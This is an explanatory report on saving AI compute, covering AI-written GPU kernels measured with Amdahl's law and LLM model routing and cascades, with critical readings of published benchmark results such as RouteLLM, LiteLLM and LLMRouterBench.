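Ads models probably offer more room for speed-ups because they contain many operations that no library covers. *KernelEvolve* (2025) counts over 200 operations just for preparing raw data, such as hashing identifiers and shortening lists. Meta's researchers measured speed-ups over PyTorch on single operations, ranging from 1.25× for a retrieval step to 17× for part of a normalisation layer on MTIA.

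Sometimes having a kernel at all matters more than how fast it runs. If MTIA has no kernel for one of the data preparation steps, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers with ordinary processors and send it over the network. In one service that worked this way, the median request took 58 milliseconds. Preparation took about 4 milliseconds and the call to the MTIA servers took 42, leaving about 12 for the extra network trip. By Amdahl's law, faster preparation alone would speed up the request by at most 7%. But kernels that let MTIA prepare the data itself would also remove the network trip. At the same preparation speed, a request would then take about 46 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.26×.

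The savings from speeding up one model also depend on that model's share of the company's computing. Meta's ads system often includes more than 1,500 models. If Andromeda used 5% of Meta's GPU time, cutting its GPU time by 37.5% would free about 1.9% of the GPUs.

### Fast kernels for operations that take little time

Most other published figures are for single operations. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin, September 2026) describes how the data company Databricks used AI agents to write kernels for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B. On a B200, individual kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. These are the company's own figures, and Li and colleagues give no speed-up for the whole model.

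The paper's one worked example is a kernel for generating text with a gated delta network. Its best speed-up at any input size was 1.6×, below the headline range of 1.8–5.2×. The original kernel took 25 microseconds and the fastest new version took 18. If a model had 40 such layers and needed 10 milliseconds per token, saving 7 microseconds in each layer would make the model only about 3% faster.

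*Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time each operation takes inside real models. Its system runs a PyTorch model on sample inputs and records the operations the model performs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then writes a kernel for each selected operation and revises it up to 50 times. The system uses a new kernel only where it is faster than PyTorch's own.

For Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, the new softmax kernel ran 2.83 times as fast as PyTorch's, but softmax took only 5.9% of the recorded time. Multiplying by the parameter matrices took 90%, and the new kernel for this step ran at a quarter of PyTorch's speed, so the system kept PyTorch's. By Amdahl's law, the softmax kernel makes the recorded operations about 4% faster overall.

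In ResNet-50, the image classifier, the largest speed-up was 1.52×, for a pooling step that took 0.12% of the time. An addition step had a speed-up of only 1.26×, but it took 13.7% of the time and so saved about 70 times as much time. The four improved operations together give a gain of about 3%. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the improved operations took 0.6% of the time, and the overall gain is less than 0.2%. These totals cover only the recorded operations, so the gain for a whole model could be smaller.

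The operations that take the most time tend to be ones experts have already tuned. Across four models, the new kernels beat PyTorch on 13 of 24 operations that use its open-source code, but on only 1 of 9 that rely on proprietary or chip makers' libraries. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, operations on parameter matrices and attention took 81% of the recorded time, and the new kernels for both were slower than the existing ones, almost 50 times slower for attention.

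LinkedIn's figures for 2026 look better but are harder to interpret. According to a case study summarised by the software company ZenML (2026), LinkedIn's AI agents wrote kernels that were 1.9 to 3.2 times as fast, and LinkedIn saved 64.7% of GPU-hours on training jobs, equivalent to a 2.8× speed-up. Even kernels 3.2 times as fast could produce that saving on their own only if the kernels they replaced had taken up 94% of the original running time. LinkedIn also used PyTorch's compiler, which probably accounts for part of the saving.

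The University of Washington's SyFI team applied the same kind of search to a whole serving program. Its VibeServe system chooses the kernels and writes the scheduler, batching code and memory management for one model, chip and workload. Across six case studies, it matched vLLM and SGLang, another common serving program, on a mainstream set-up. As with single kernels, the large gains came where experts had done less work, and VibeServe ran 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual set-ups.

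The table separates each project's measurements of single operations from its measurements of a whole run or service. I did not calculate anything for projects that give too little information.

| Project | Baseline | Single operations | Whole run or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini training | Engineers' tile-size rule | 1.23× | 1.01× (1% less time) |
| AlphaEvolve, FlashAttention | Compiler-optimised code | up to 1.325× | not given |
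| KernelEvolve, Andromeda inference | PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries | not given | over 1.6× |
| KernelEvolve, ads training on MTIA | not given | not given | over 1.25× |
| KernelEvolve, selected operations | PyTorch | 1.25–17× | not given |
| Databricks, Qwen 3.5 122B | Best kernels in vLLM | 1.8–5.2× | not given |
| Kernel Forge, Gemma 4 E2B | PyTorch | 2.83× (softmax) | about 1.04×, calculated for recorded operations |
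| Kernel Forge, ResNet-50 | PyTorch | up to 1.52× | about 1.03×, calculated for recorded operations |
| LinkedIn, training jobs | not given | 1.9–3.2× | 2.8×, including the compiler's effect |
| VibeServe | vLLM and SGLang | not given | about 1× on a mainstream set-up, 1.69–6.27× on unusual ones |

### Adding up small gains

A developer can combine many small gains of around 1%, because each new kernel shortens a different part of the run. Suppose that 20 different operations each take 4% of a run, and that new kernels make all of them 1.23 times as fast. Each kernel alone cuts the original running time by 0.75%. Together they cut it by 15%, which makes the run 1.18 times as fast.

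Each successive speed-up of the same operations helps less. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, 80 on arithmetic and 20 on communication that does not overlap with it. Doubling the speed of all the arithmetic kernels cuts the step to 60 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.67×. A second doubling cuts it to 40 milliseconds, a further 1.5×, and a third to 30, a further 1.33×. Communication now takes two thirds of the step, and no improvement to the arithmetic can get the step below 20 milliseconds. At that point the developer would gain more from sending less data between chips or overlapping the transfers with the arithmetic.

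Engineers therefore need to measure the whole system again after each improvement. *GEAK v4*, the latest version of AMD's kernel-writing system, can start from a running service instead of a single kernel. It looks for the service's bottlenecks and tests each change on the actual system.

### The cost of upkeep

Specialised kernels need continual maintenance. At Meta, the number of kernels grows with the number of combinations of chip type, model design and operation, which is already in the thousands. Meta's researchers estimate that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip. At that rate, 200 data-preparation operations would take between 8 and 31 years of expert time per chip type. New hardware generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and make much of the old tuning obsolete. Meta plans four generations of its MTIA chip in two years.

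A shared programming language reduces some of this work. Meta has more than 8,000 kernels in Triton, which can compile the same code for NVIDIA, AMD and MTIA chips. But the code still needs to be tuned for each chip.

Specialising kernels for particular input sizes means that more of them are needed. Databricks's fastest version of its gated delta network kernel is safe only for batches of four and vectors of 128 numbers, so the serving program needs other kernels for other sizes and code to pick the right one. Li and colleagues found that AI agents could write draft kernels cheaply and in parallel, but that checking them was slow because each kernel has to run on a real GPU, in isolation and more than once.

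Automation can still make much of this work practical. Meta reports that KernelEvolve does in hours work that used to take experts weeks. The company says engineers mainly have to collect a new chip's manuals and programming advice, and the system then writes, tests and corrects the kernels on its own.

Whether a faster kernel is worth this effort depends largely on how many chips will run it. A kernel that makes a 10,000-chip training run 1% shorter saves as much chip time as 100 chips provide over the original run. On a service with eight chips, the same percentage saves less than a tenth of a chip, but checking the kernel takes about as much work. Brodsky and colleagues recommend spending more of the search on operations that take up a large share of the running time and still have weak kernels. Their system gave every operation the same number of revisions, so it spent much of its budget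 on operations that barely affected the total running time.

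## How does model routing save compute?

Model routing can save compute by sending easier requests to models that need less computation. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) reports that small models match the strongest ones on classification, extraction and short factual questions, and fall behind mainly on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous prompts and specialist subjects. The best choice of model also depends on the task, since one model may be better at mathematics and another at code. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) notes that it can also depend on the user, because some people want a short answer and others a detailed one.

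A model router usually chooses once per request among complete models, which may have different owners and prices. The selection of experts inside a mixture-of-experts model is a separate process. Developers train it together with the rest of the model, and an application can't see or change it. A request goes through both processes if the router picks a mixture-of-experts model.

### The decision rule

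Most routers follow some version of one rule. For each available model, the router predicts how good the answer would be and what it would cost, and then picks the model with the highest value of:

predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

Here λ is the minimum gain in quality required for each extra unit of cost. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost, and as λ rises it chooses cheaper models more often. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that this rule gives the highest expected quality for a given average budget if the predictions are right. When two models tie, the router picks between them at random, in the proportion that uses up the budget.

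In their example, model A costs 0.9 per request and model B costs 1. With λ = 1, the scores are:

| Request | Quality, A | Quality, B | Score, A | Score, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | A |
| Code | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | B |
| General | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | either |

If λ rises above 1, all the general requests go to A. The code requests stay with B until λ passes 3, because B's answers to them score 0.3 higher and use only 0.1 more compute.

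The compute a model will use on a request is fairly easy to predict from the length of the request and of the model's usual output. The quality of its answer is much harder to predict, and Dekoninck and colleagues find that routing fails without good estimates of it. The designs below differ mainly in how they estimate quality.

### Predicting quality before the answer

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between a strong model, GPT-4, and a cheap one, the open model Mixtral 8x7B. Their main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They had about 80,000 votes, but each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of them on average. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their scores there. Models in the top two tiers counted as strong and those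 in the third as cheap, so any vote between a strong model and a cheap one could help train the routers.

The router never reads an answer. One version, which uses a technique from film recommendation called matrix factorisation, works as follows:

1. A small model turns the request into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The router combines this vector with a learned vector for each of the two models, which gives each model a score for this request.
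3. It converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the strong model's answer would win, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strong score − cheap score)).
4. If the probability is at least α, a threshold that the developer sets, the request goes to the strong model. Otherwise it goes to the cheap one.

Training adjusts the vectors to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For example, if the strong model's score is higher by 0.4, its chance of winning is 60%. The request then goes to the strong model if α is 0.5 and to the cheap one if α is 0.7. A developer who wants to send 30% of requests to the strong model can run the router on a sample of past requests and set α so that 30% of the predictions exceed it.

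This is close to the general rule of maximising quality minus λ × cost, which, for two models at fixed prices, also means using the strong model whenever its predicted advantage in quality exceeds a threshold. But the probability of winning is only a rough measure of that advantage, because a slightly better answer and a far better one both count as a win.

Votes from a chat site also don't cover every kind of request. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, routers trained only on the votes did about as well as picking a model at random. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, improved every router.

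The saving depends on whether a router can predict which requests the cheap model will get right, not just how often it is right on average. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, a strong one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that can't distinguish between requests. The router gives the cheap model a 90% chance of being right on every request, which is accurate on average. If the service needs 98% accuracy, the router has to send a random 89% of requests to the strong model. Even if the strong model costs 25 times as much, the saving is only 1.12×.

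An average target can also hide serious failures. A weaker model that is right 99% of the time may still get every question about a certain drug interaction wrong. For such subjects, a developer can require the router to use the stronger model.

### Escalating after seeing an answer

A cascade runs a small model on every request, checks its answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the answer looks inadequate. The decision to escalate is based on an actual answer rather than a prediction of its quality. But when a request escalates, the cascade has used compute on an answer it discards, and the user has to wait for both models in turn.

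The usual test is whether the cheap model's confidence exceeds some threshold. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, object that language models are often confidently wrong, especially on the reasoning questions where escalation would help most. A developer who wants at most 5% wrong answers therefore can't tell which threshold to set, and has to search for one again whenever the models or the subject matter change. Their alternative sets the threshold from questions with known answers:

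1. The developer asks the cheap model each of these questions 16 times and records the share of attempts that missed the correct answer. If it was right in 12 of 16 attempts, the score is 0.25.
2. The developer chooses an error rate, say 5%, and sets the threshold so that about 95% of the recorded scores are at or below it.
3. For a new question, the cascade again draws 16 answers from the cheap model. It scores each different answer by the share of attempts that did not give it, and keeps those at or below the threshold.
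4. If exactly one answer remains, the cascade accepts it. If several or none remain, the question goes to the strong model.

Suppose 10 of the 16 attempts give answer A, 4 give B, and C and D get one each. The scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.94 for the others. With a threshold of 0.5, only A remains and the cascade accepts it. With a threshold of 0.8, B remains too, so the cascade escalates the question. Lowering the permitted error rate raises the threshold, so the cascade escalates more questions.

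The set of remaining answers contains the correct one at least 95% of the time if new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. With two models, the cascade therefore accepts a wrong answer on at most 10% of questions, and Dou and colleagues argue that the share is usually nearer 5%. The guarantee is an average and doesn't apply to each question or subject separately. The method also needs a limited set of possible answers, so it doesn't yet work for essays or most code.

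The 16 attempts are a bigger problem for compute. Dou and colleagues also draw 16 answers from the strong model, so their comparison is fair on its own terms, but an ordinary service would ask the strong model only once. If the strong model uses five times as much compute per answer, 16 answers from the weak model use about 3.2 times as much as one from the strong model, before counting any saving from reading the question only once.

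Dekoninck and colleagues combine a router with a cascade. Their system can start with any model. After each answer, it updates its quality estimates and either stops or picks another model, skipping any that look unpromising.

### Choosing the length of the answer too

Longer answers cost more to generate than shorter ones from the same model. The routers described so far assume each model's usual answer length, so they assign it one cost and one quality for a given request and can't choose a shorter answer from a strong model. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) chooses a model and a token limit together. If a strong model costs five times as much per token as a cheap one, 100 tokens from the strong model cost as much as 500 from the cheap one, and may give a better answer.

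R2-Router's training data contains about 7.4 million answers, which 15 models gave to 30,968 questions under 16 length settings, ranging from 10 tokens to no stated limit. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 1. For each combination of model and length setting, a small neural network learned to predict the grade from the question alone. When a new question arrives, the router weighs all 240 predicted grades against cost, using a rescaled version of the usual rule, and prompts the chosen model to "use at most" the chosen number of tokens. If a question needs a detailed answer, the predicted grades at short lengths should be low, so the router picks a longer limit or another model.

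A router can also limit the length of the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

Xue and colleagues claim that R2-Router matches the quality of earlier routers at a quarter to a fifth of the cost, on data they collected themselves. Choosing a route takes up to 400 milliseconds, which they say is less than 1% of the time a model needs to write its answer. The share would be larger for the very short answers the router sometimes requests.

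### The basic sum

Suppose a strong model uses five units of compute per request, a weaker one uses one, and a service currently sends every request to the strong model.

| Set-up | Cost per request | Share of original cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 5 | 100% | 1× |
| Router, 70% to the cheap model | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 | 44% | 2.3× |
| Cascade, 30% escalated | 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 | 50% | 2× |
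| Router, with 10% of all requests rerun | 2.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.7 | 54% | 1.9× |

In the last row, the router sends 10% of all requests to the weaker model by mistake, and the service must rerun them on the strong one. This assumes somebody notices the bad answers. If nobody does, compute use stays at 44% and users get worse answers.

In the table, the cascade handles easier requests than the router with mistakes, because only 30% of them need the strong model instead of 40%. If the cascade had to escalate 40%, it would use 3 units of compute, or 60% of the original. So on the same requests, this imperfect router still uses slightly less compute than a cascade that never misjudges an answer.

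For a router without reruns, the general formula is:

saving = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/r)

where s is the share of requests that go to the strong model and r is the ratio of the two models' costs. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with s as the part that stays the same. If 30% of requests need the strong model, the saving can't exceed 3.3×, even if the cheap model is free. A cascade breaks even when the share of answers it accepts equals the cheap model's cost divided by the strong model's, as Dou and colleagues show. In this example, a cascade that accepts fewer than 20% of the cheap answers costs more than using the strong model for everything.

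The formula also assumes that all requests are equally long. Hard requests, which stay on the strong model, are often longer. If the hard 30% use three times as many tokens as the rest, the original cost is 8 units per request and the routed cost is 5.2, so the saving falls from 2.3× to 1.5×. Elbakoury and colleagues give a more extreme example, with a price ratio of 25 and 2% of requests going to the strong model. The formula gives a saving of 16.9×, but if those requests are 100 times as long as the others, the actual saving is 1.46×.

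### Running and training the router

A router is usually cheap to run. The most expensive one that Ong and colleagues tested cost $39 per million requests, at most 0.4% of what GPT-4 cost for the same requests. But Mixtral cost about a hundredth as much per token as GPT-4 ($0.24 per million tokens against $24.70), so that router could add up to 40% to the cost of a Mixtral answer. The matrix factorisation router cost $3.32 per million requests, which adds about 3%.

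Training can cost more. To learn which model suits which request, a developer may have to run every candidate model on every training example and grade the results. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculate the number of requests a service must handle before it recovers this expense:

break-even requests = cost of training data ÷ saving per request

If a developer collects training data for the router by running both models from the basic sum on 10,000 past requests, that takes 60,000 units of compute. The router saves 2.8 units per request, so it recovers that compute after about 21,000 requests. That number is trivial for a large chatbot but could matter for a small company, especially one choosing among a dozen models. Lai and colleagues found that 33–41% of the possible training results were enough for competitive routing, if the developer picked the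 informative ones. Ong and colleagues kept costs down by reusing existing votes and GPT-4 answers, and spent about $700 on 120,000 extra comparisons.

Some of this expense recurs. When a developer updates a model, or users start asking different kinds of questions, the router becomes less accurate and needs new data.

### Conversations and lost caches

When a model processes a conversation, the serving software caches the attention keys and values for each token. On the next turn, the model can reuse them and process only the new text. A different model has to process the whole conversation from the start.

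*MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng et al., 2026) uses the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which charges $3.00 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. Sonnet can reread a 20,000-token conversation from its cache for 0.6 cents, while a cheaper model charging a fifth of Sonnet's normal input price, or $0.60 per million tokens, would have to read it afresh for 1.2 cents. If output costs $15 per million tokens on Sonnet and $3 on the cheaper model, a 300-token reply brings the totals to 1.05 and 1.29 cents, so using the cheaper model costs 23% more for this turn. It saves money immediately only if the reply is longer than 500 tokens, although it may save money later if the conversation stays with it, because it will then have its own cache.

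Xue and colleagues correct for this by giving the router an estimate of how much of the conversation each model has cached:

cost = input price × prompt tokens − (input price − cached price) × cached tokens + output price × output tokens

For a developer that runs its own models, the paper sets the cached price near zero. This is reasonable as an estimate of the arithmetic required, but it ignores the chip memory that a stored cache occupies between turns.

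*Switchcraft* (2026) describes a conversation that goes from model A to model B and back to A. When it returns, A can reuse its cache from the first turn, but still has to read everything added since. In simulated conversations with separate caches for each model, this reuse cut the estimated cost of choosing a model every turn by 64.7%. Choosing a model only on the first turn cut the cost by a further 19.2%, but lowered the accuracy of the answers by 5.74 percentage points.

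One model usually cannot use another's cache directly, because the two have different numbers of layers and attention heads and represent text differently. *CacheBridge* (2026) describes methods that translate a cache from one model to another in the same family, so that switching models doesn't require processing all the text again. Moving and installing the translated cache also takes time.

Long conversations also make quality harder to predict. After a discussion of COVID symptoms, "what should I eat?" is a medical question, but a router that receives only the latest message can't identify it as one. A router that receives the full history can make the opposite error, for instance by rating a simple follow-up as difficult because it comes after a long piece of code.

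### Agents and early errors

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, each using the results of earlier ones. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) points out that if a cheap model makes a small mistake in the first step, the mistake carries into every later step, however capable the later models are. A router that treats each step as a separate request cannot account for this. *AgentRouter* (2026) makes the same criticism of routers designed for single questions.

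A two-point difference in success rate that hardly matters in a chatbot can be serious in an agent, because one failed step can ruin a long task. Suppose a task has ten equally long steps, all of which must succeed, and the strong model succeeds at each step 99% of the time. It then completes 90% of tasks. If a router gives seven of the steps to a smaller model that succeeds at each one 97% of the time, only 78% of tasks are completed. Each attempt still uses only 44% of the compute, a 2.3× saving, but the saving per completed task is 2.0×, and the number of failures more than doubles.

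Training data is also harder to collect for agents, because a step that looks fine on its own may cause trouble later. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests a cheaper model on a step by running the whole task with that substitution, and accepts the cheaper model only if the task still succeeds in the same number of steps. In *Planner-as-Router*, the model that plans the task also chooses a model for each part as it writes the plan, so it can take later steps into account.

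### Price is not FLOP

Routing studies usually measure savings in dollars at list prices. Customers who pay by the token save that money, but computation can fall by more or less than spending. Elbakoury and colleagues note that providers set prices according to a model's capability as well as what it costs to serve. If the strong model costs five times as much as the cheap one but needs only twice the FLOP, sending 70% of requests to the cheap model cuts spending by 2.3× and computation by 1.5×. If the strong model needs ten times the FLOP, the same routing cuts computation by 2.7×. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't convert the 100-fold price gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral into FLOP.

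Price is not proportional to FLOP, even within one model. In the illustrative price list that Elbakoury and colleagues use, an output token costs six times as much as an input token, although each takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. The gap makes sense because generating output uses much less of a chip's peak speed than reading input does. Chip time is therefore a better guide than FLOP to how much hardware routing frees.

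Even chip time does not fall in proportion to the number of requests. In the earlier example, an H100 took 11.3 microseconds to multiply a 4096 × 4096 matrix for a batch of 256 users. If a router sends 70% of those users elsewhere, the H100 still takes about 10.4 microseconds for the remaining 77, because it has to load the same parameters. To benefit, the developer has to combine the remaining traffic on fewer copies of the strong model and use the freed chips for something else. A service with ten copies could shut down about seven, but a service with one copy has to keep it running and also needs additional capacity for the weaker model.

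## How much does routing save when it is tested?

Routing cut costs about sevenfold in its best-known test, but by less than a third in a much larger one where routers had to match the strongest model's accuracy. The savings depend heavily on how much loss of quality is acceptable and how good the cheap model is.

### RouteLLM's results

In the best-known test, from 2024, Ong and colleagues tried their routers for GPT-4 and Mixtral on three sets of questions: MT Bench, 160 open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades; the multiple-choice test MMLU; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured quality as the share of the gap between the two models that the router closed:

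gap recovered = (router's score − cheap model's score) ÷ (strong model's score − cheap model's score)

For each test, the table shows their best router at the point where it recovers half the gap between the two models. The last column is calculated from the models' prices.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Router's score | Share sent to GPT-4 | Share needed with random routing | Saving over random routing | Saving over GPT-4 alone |
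|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 9.3 | 8.8 (95%) | 13% | 49% | 3.66× | 7.0× |
| MMLU | 81 | 75 (92%) | 35% | 50% | 1.41× | 2.8× |
| GSM8K | 86 | 75 (87%) | 34% | 50% | 1.49× | 2.9× |

The savings of 3.66×, 1.41× and 1.49× are relative to a router that picks at random, although the paper presents them as savings over GPT-4. Random routing recovers half the gap by sending about half the requests to GPT-4, so it already costs about half as much as using GPT-4 for every request.

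Recovering only half the gap also leaves quality much lower on some tests. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers rises from 14% to 25%. If the router has to recover 80% of the gap, the savings over random routing fall to 2.49× on MT Bench, 1.14× on MMLU and 1.27× on GSM8K.

The MT Bench result became the best known because it was the largest saving and the project advertised it. In their description of the software, Ong and colleagues claim savings of up to 85% at 95% of GPT-4's performance, and they name no test except MT Bench. Their announcement also reports savings of 45% on MMLU and 35% on GSM8K at the same performance level. Random routing would have achieved most of the MMLU saving, since the trained router was only 14% cheaper than random routing on that test.

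MT Bench was an easy case because Mixtral alone was already close to GPT-4, with a score that works out to about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's, at a hundredth of the price. On GSM8K, Mixtral's score was about 74% of GPT-4's, so the router had to close about 80% of the gap to reach 95%. The MT Bench questions also resembled the router's training data more closely than the GSM8K questions did.

The routers did carry over to other models without retraining. The best ones recovered 80% of the performance gap between Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, and between two sizes of Llama 3.1, with at most about half as many calls to the stronger model as random routing needed. However, these tests also used MT Bench.

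### Random assignment as a control

Sending half of all requests to a cheap model saves money even if those requests are chosen at random. Testing whether a router's decisions add anything requires comparing it with random assignment that sends each model as many requests as the router does.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* includes this control. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models, tested two of its own routers. The rule-based router scores each prompt for features such as code or explicit requests for reasoning. The semantic router compares the prompt's meaning with labelled examples and uses the most expensive model, the flagship, when no example matches well enough.

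The test used 300 prompts and three of Google's Gemini models. A model from another company compared each answer with the flagship's. Ties counted as half a win, so a router whose answers were as good as the flagship's would score 50%. Ninety of the prompts also had exact answers that a program could check.

| Set-up | Cost | Win rate against flagship | Exact answers correct, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
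| Flagship only | $9.32 | 50.0% | 82 |
| Semantic router | $3.89 | 46.8% | 82 |
| Rule-based router | $3.89 | 41.5% | 71 |
| Random, with the rule-based router's mix | $3.78 | 39.2% | 68 |
| Cheap model only | $0.25 | 43.7% | 81 |

The rule-based router's win rate was 2.3 points above that of random assignment, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 4.8, so the difference could be due to chance. The router also did worse than the cheap model alone and cost about 16 times as much.

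Its rules identified the type of prompt but not whether the cheap model could answer it. They sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheap model and 97% of code prompts to the middle one. The cheap model was good enough for only 50% of the chat prompts, compared with 90% of the reasoning questions. The middle model was a poor choice anyway. It cost 14 times as much as the cheap model because it wrote so much reasoning before answering, and it got only 63 of the exact answers right.

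LiteLLM's test is weak evidence that even the semantic router chose well which prompts to send to the flagship. LiteLLM concludes that the router's decisions added value because it beat random assignment by 7.7 points, but the random control used the rule-based router's mix of models, which relied heavily on the weak middle model. The semantic router sent 38% of prompts to the flagship. If the rest went to the cheap model, as the total cost suggests, random assignment with that mix would be expected to score 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 43.7% = 46.1%, and the router scored 46.8%. At a more cautious setting, with 52% going to the flagship, random assignment would be expected to score 47.0%, and the router scored 48.2%. Both differences are smaller than the margin of error. The grading was also noisy. The judge model's verdict changed on 32% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, and LiteLLM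 counted those pairs as ties.

### LLMRouterBench

A fair comparison of routers also has to give them all the same models and questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMRouterBench*, with 33 models and 21 datasets. They collected 391,645 answers, which they round up to "over 400K". One part of the benchmark uses 20 small models of similar size and compares routers only on accuracy. The other uses 13 leading models of 2025 with very different prices.

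The table gives results for the second part, averaged over ten datasets. The two-model routers chose between GPT-5 and the cheaper Qwen3-235B.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect router | 85.7% | $23 |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6% | $124 |
| GraphRouter, most accurate setting | 67.8% | $150 |
| RouteLLM (two models) | 67.7% | $111 |
| GPT-5 only | 66.0% | $126 |
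| FrugalGPT (two-model cascade) | 59.7% | $59 |
| HybridLLM (two models) | 57.6% | $19 |
| Qwen3-235B only | 55.7% | $7 |
| Random choice among all 13 models | 53.5% | $52 |

Only three of these routers beat GPT-5, the best single model. Avengers-Pro saved the most while at least matching GPT-5's accuracy, at 31.7%, or 1.46×. RouteLLM saved 11%, or 1.13×, although Li and colleagues tested it at only one threshold. Nearly all of its saving came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On the full set, GPT-5 got 47.9% right for $57.25 and Qwen3-235B got 53.8% right for $0.20.

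The saving is much larger if the service can accept lower accuracy. At another setting, Avengers-Pro scored 60.4% for $14, while GPT-5 cost 8.7 times as much. That score recovers a little under half the gap between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, so the result is comparable to RouteLLM's sevenfold saving on MT Bench. A random mix of Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 with the same accuracy would cost about $61, so at this setting the router's decisions and its larger choice of models did lower the cost.

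OpenRouter, a commercial service with its own set of models, scored 49.7% on the nine datasets it could handle. On the same datasets, GPT-5 averaged 65.6% and random choice among the benchmark's 13 models averaged 55.0%. OpenRouter's set included GPT-5, the best single model, so it could have matched GPT-5's score by sending it every query.

Avengers-Pro uses a simple method. It sorts training questions into 64 groups by meaning, records how each model did in each group, and sends each new question to the model that best balanced accuracy and cost in the nearest group. Simple methods also did well in other tests. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), grouping questions this way ranked first of 16 methods on RouterBench, an older dataset, when both quality and cost counted. In the small-model part of *LLMRouterBench*, the four leading routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, while the best single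 model scored 68.0%.

There are two reasons to discount Avengers-Pro's lead. Several of the people behind the benchmark also developed this router, and they tried it at 101 settings, compared with three for GraphRouter and one for RouteLLM. The training and test questions also came from the same datasets, whereas real users' requests don't fall into such clear groups. A router can gain a lot on this kind of test just by recognising the dataset. Picking the best model for each dataset would have scored 69.2%, slightly more than Avengers-Pro.

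The perfect router is also a less realistic target than it looks, because it is chosen after seeing which models were right, so lucky guesses raise its score. GPQA, one of the datasets, has four options per question. If 20 models all guessed independently, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. In the small-model part, the perfect router scored 97% on GPQA, while the best single model scored 59%. Still, Li and colleagues show that routers miss many chances to pick a correct model. When at most three of the 20 small models were right, two of the leading routers picked a correct one less than a quarter of the time.

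### How the ranking depends on cost

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. Each router kept its own set of models, so a router with better models could rank higher despite making worse choices. The paper therefore also compared each router with the best model in its own set. Most routers were about as accurate as that model and cost about as much. Two, CARROT and vLLM Semantic Router, cut costs by roughly 35% with less than a 2% loss of accuracy. NIRT-BERT matched its best model's accuracy but cost 3.8 times as much.

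Their main ranking combines accuracy and cost:

score = 1.1 × A × C ÷ (0.1 × A + C)

Here A is accuracy and C is a cost score between 0 and 1, which rises by the same amount each time the cost halves. For a router that is right 70% of the time and costs $0.94 per thousand questions, halving the cost improves its ranking score only about as much as one extra percentage point of accuracy. The ranking therefore suits someone who cares mostly about accuracy.

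By this score, an open-source router called MIRT-BERT ranked first on the November 2025 leaderboard. Microsoft's Azure router was second, GPT-5 fifth and the commercial router Not Diamond eighth. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty but cost much more than most of the others. Lu and colleagues also found that typos and rewording often changed which model a router picked.

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 set-ups by accuracy minus a penalty for cost, and found that no router was best at every penalty level. When the ranking changed from accuracy alone to the heaviest cost penalty, RouterDC fell from first to tenth on general text questions, while MLPRouter rose from near the bottom to first on image and video questions.

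Feng and colleagues report that learned routers beat the strongest fixed model by 14.6%, but the only fixed models they tried were the smallest and largest of their 18. A fairer baseline is their EloRouter, which ignores the request and picks the model with the best overall rating. When only accuracy counted, EloRouter averaged 44.7 across all the tests, compared with 45.5 for the best router and 38.7 for the largest model. Most of the average gain therefore came from switching to a single better model. The exception was general text questions, where EloRouter scored 64 and the two best routers scored 81.

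In another test of routing, 15 real users on Slack compared pairs of answers. EloRouter's choice agreed with the users' 82.2% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the best personalised router. The test set had only eight sessions, so that difference means little.

### The cost of labels

Routing tests usually leave out the cost of collecting graded answers to train the router. Lai and colleagues point out that two routers that meet the same quality requirement and save the same amount per request can still differ greatly in how long they take to recover that cost.

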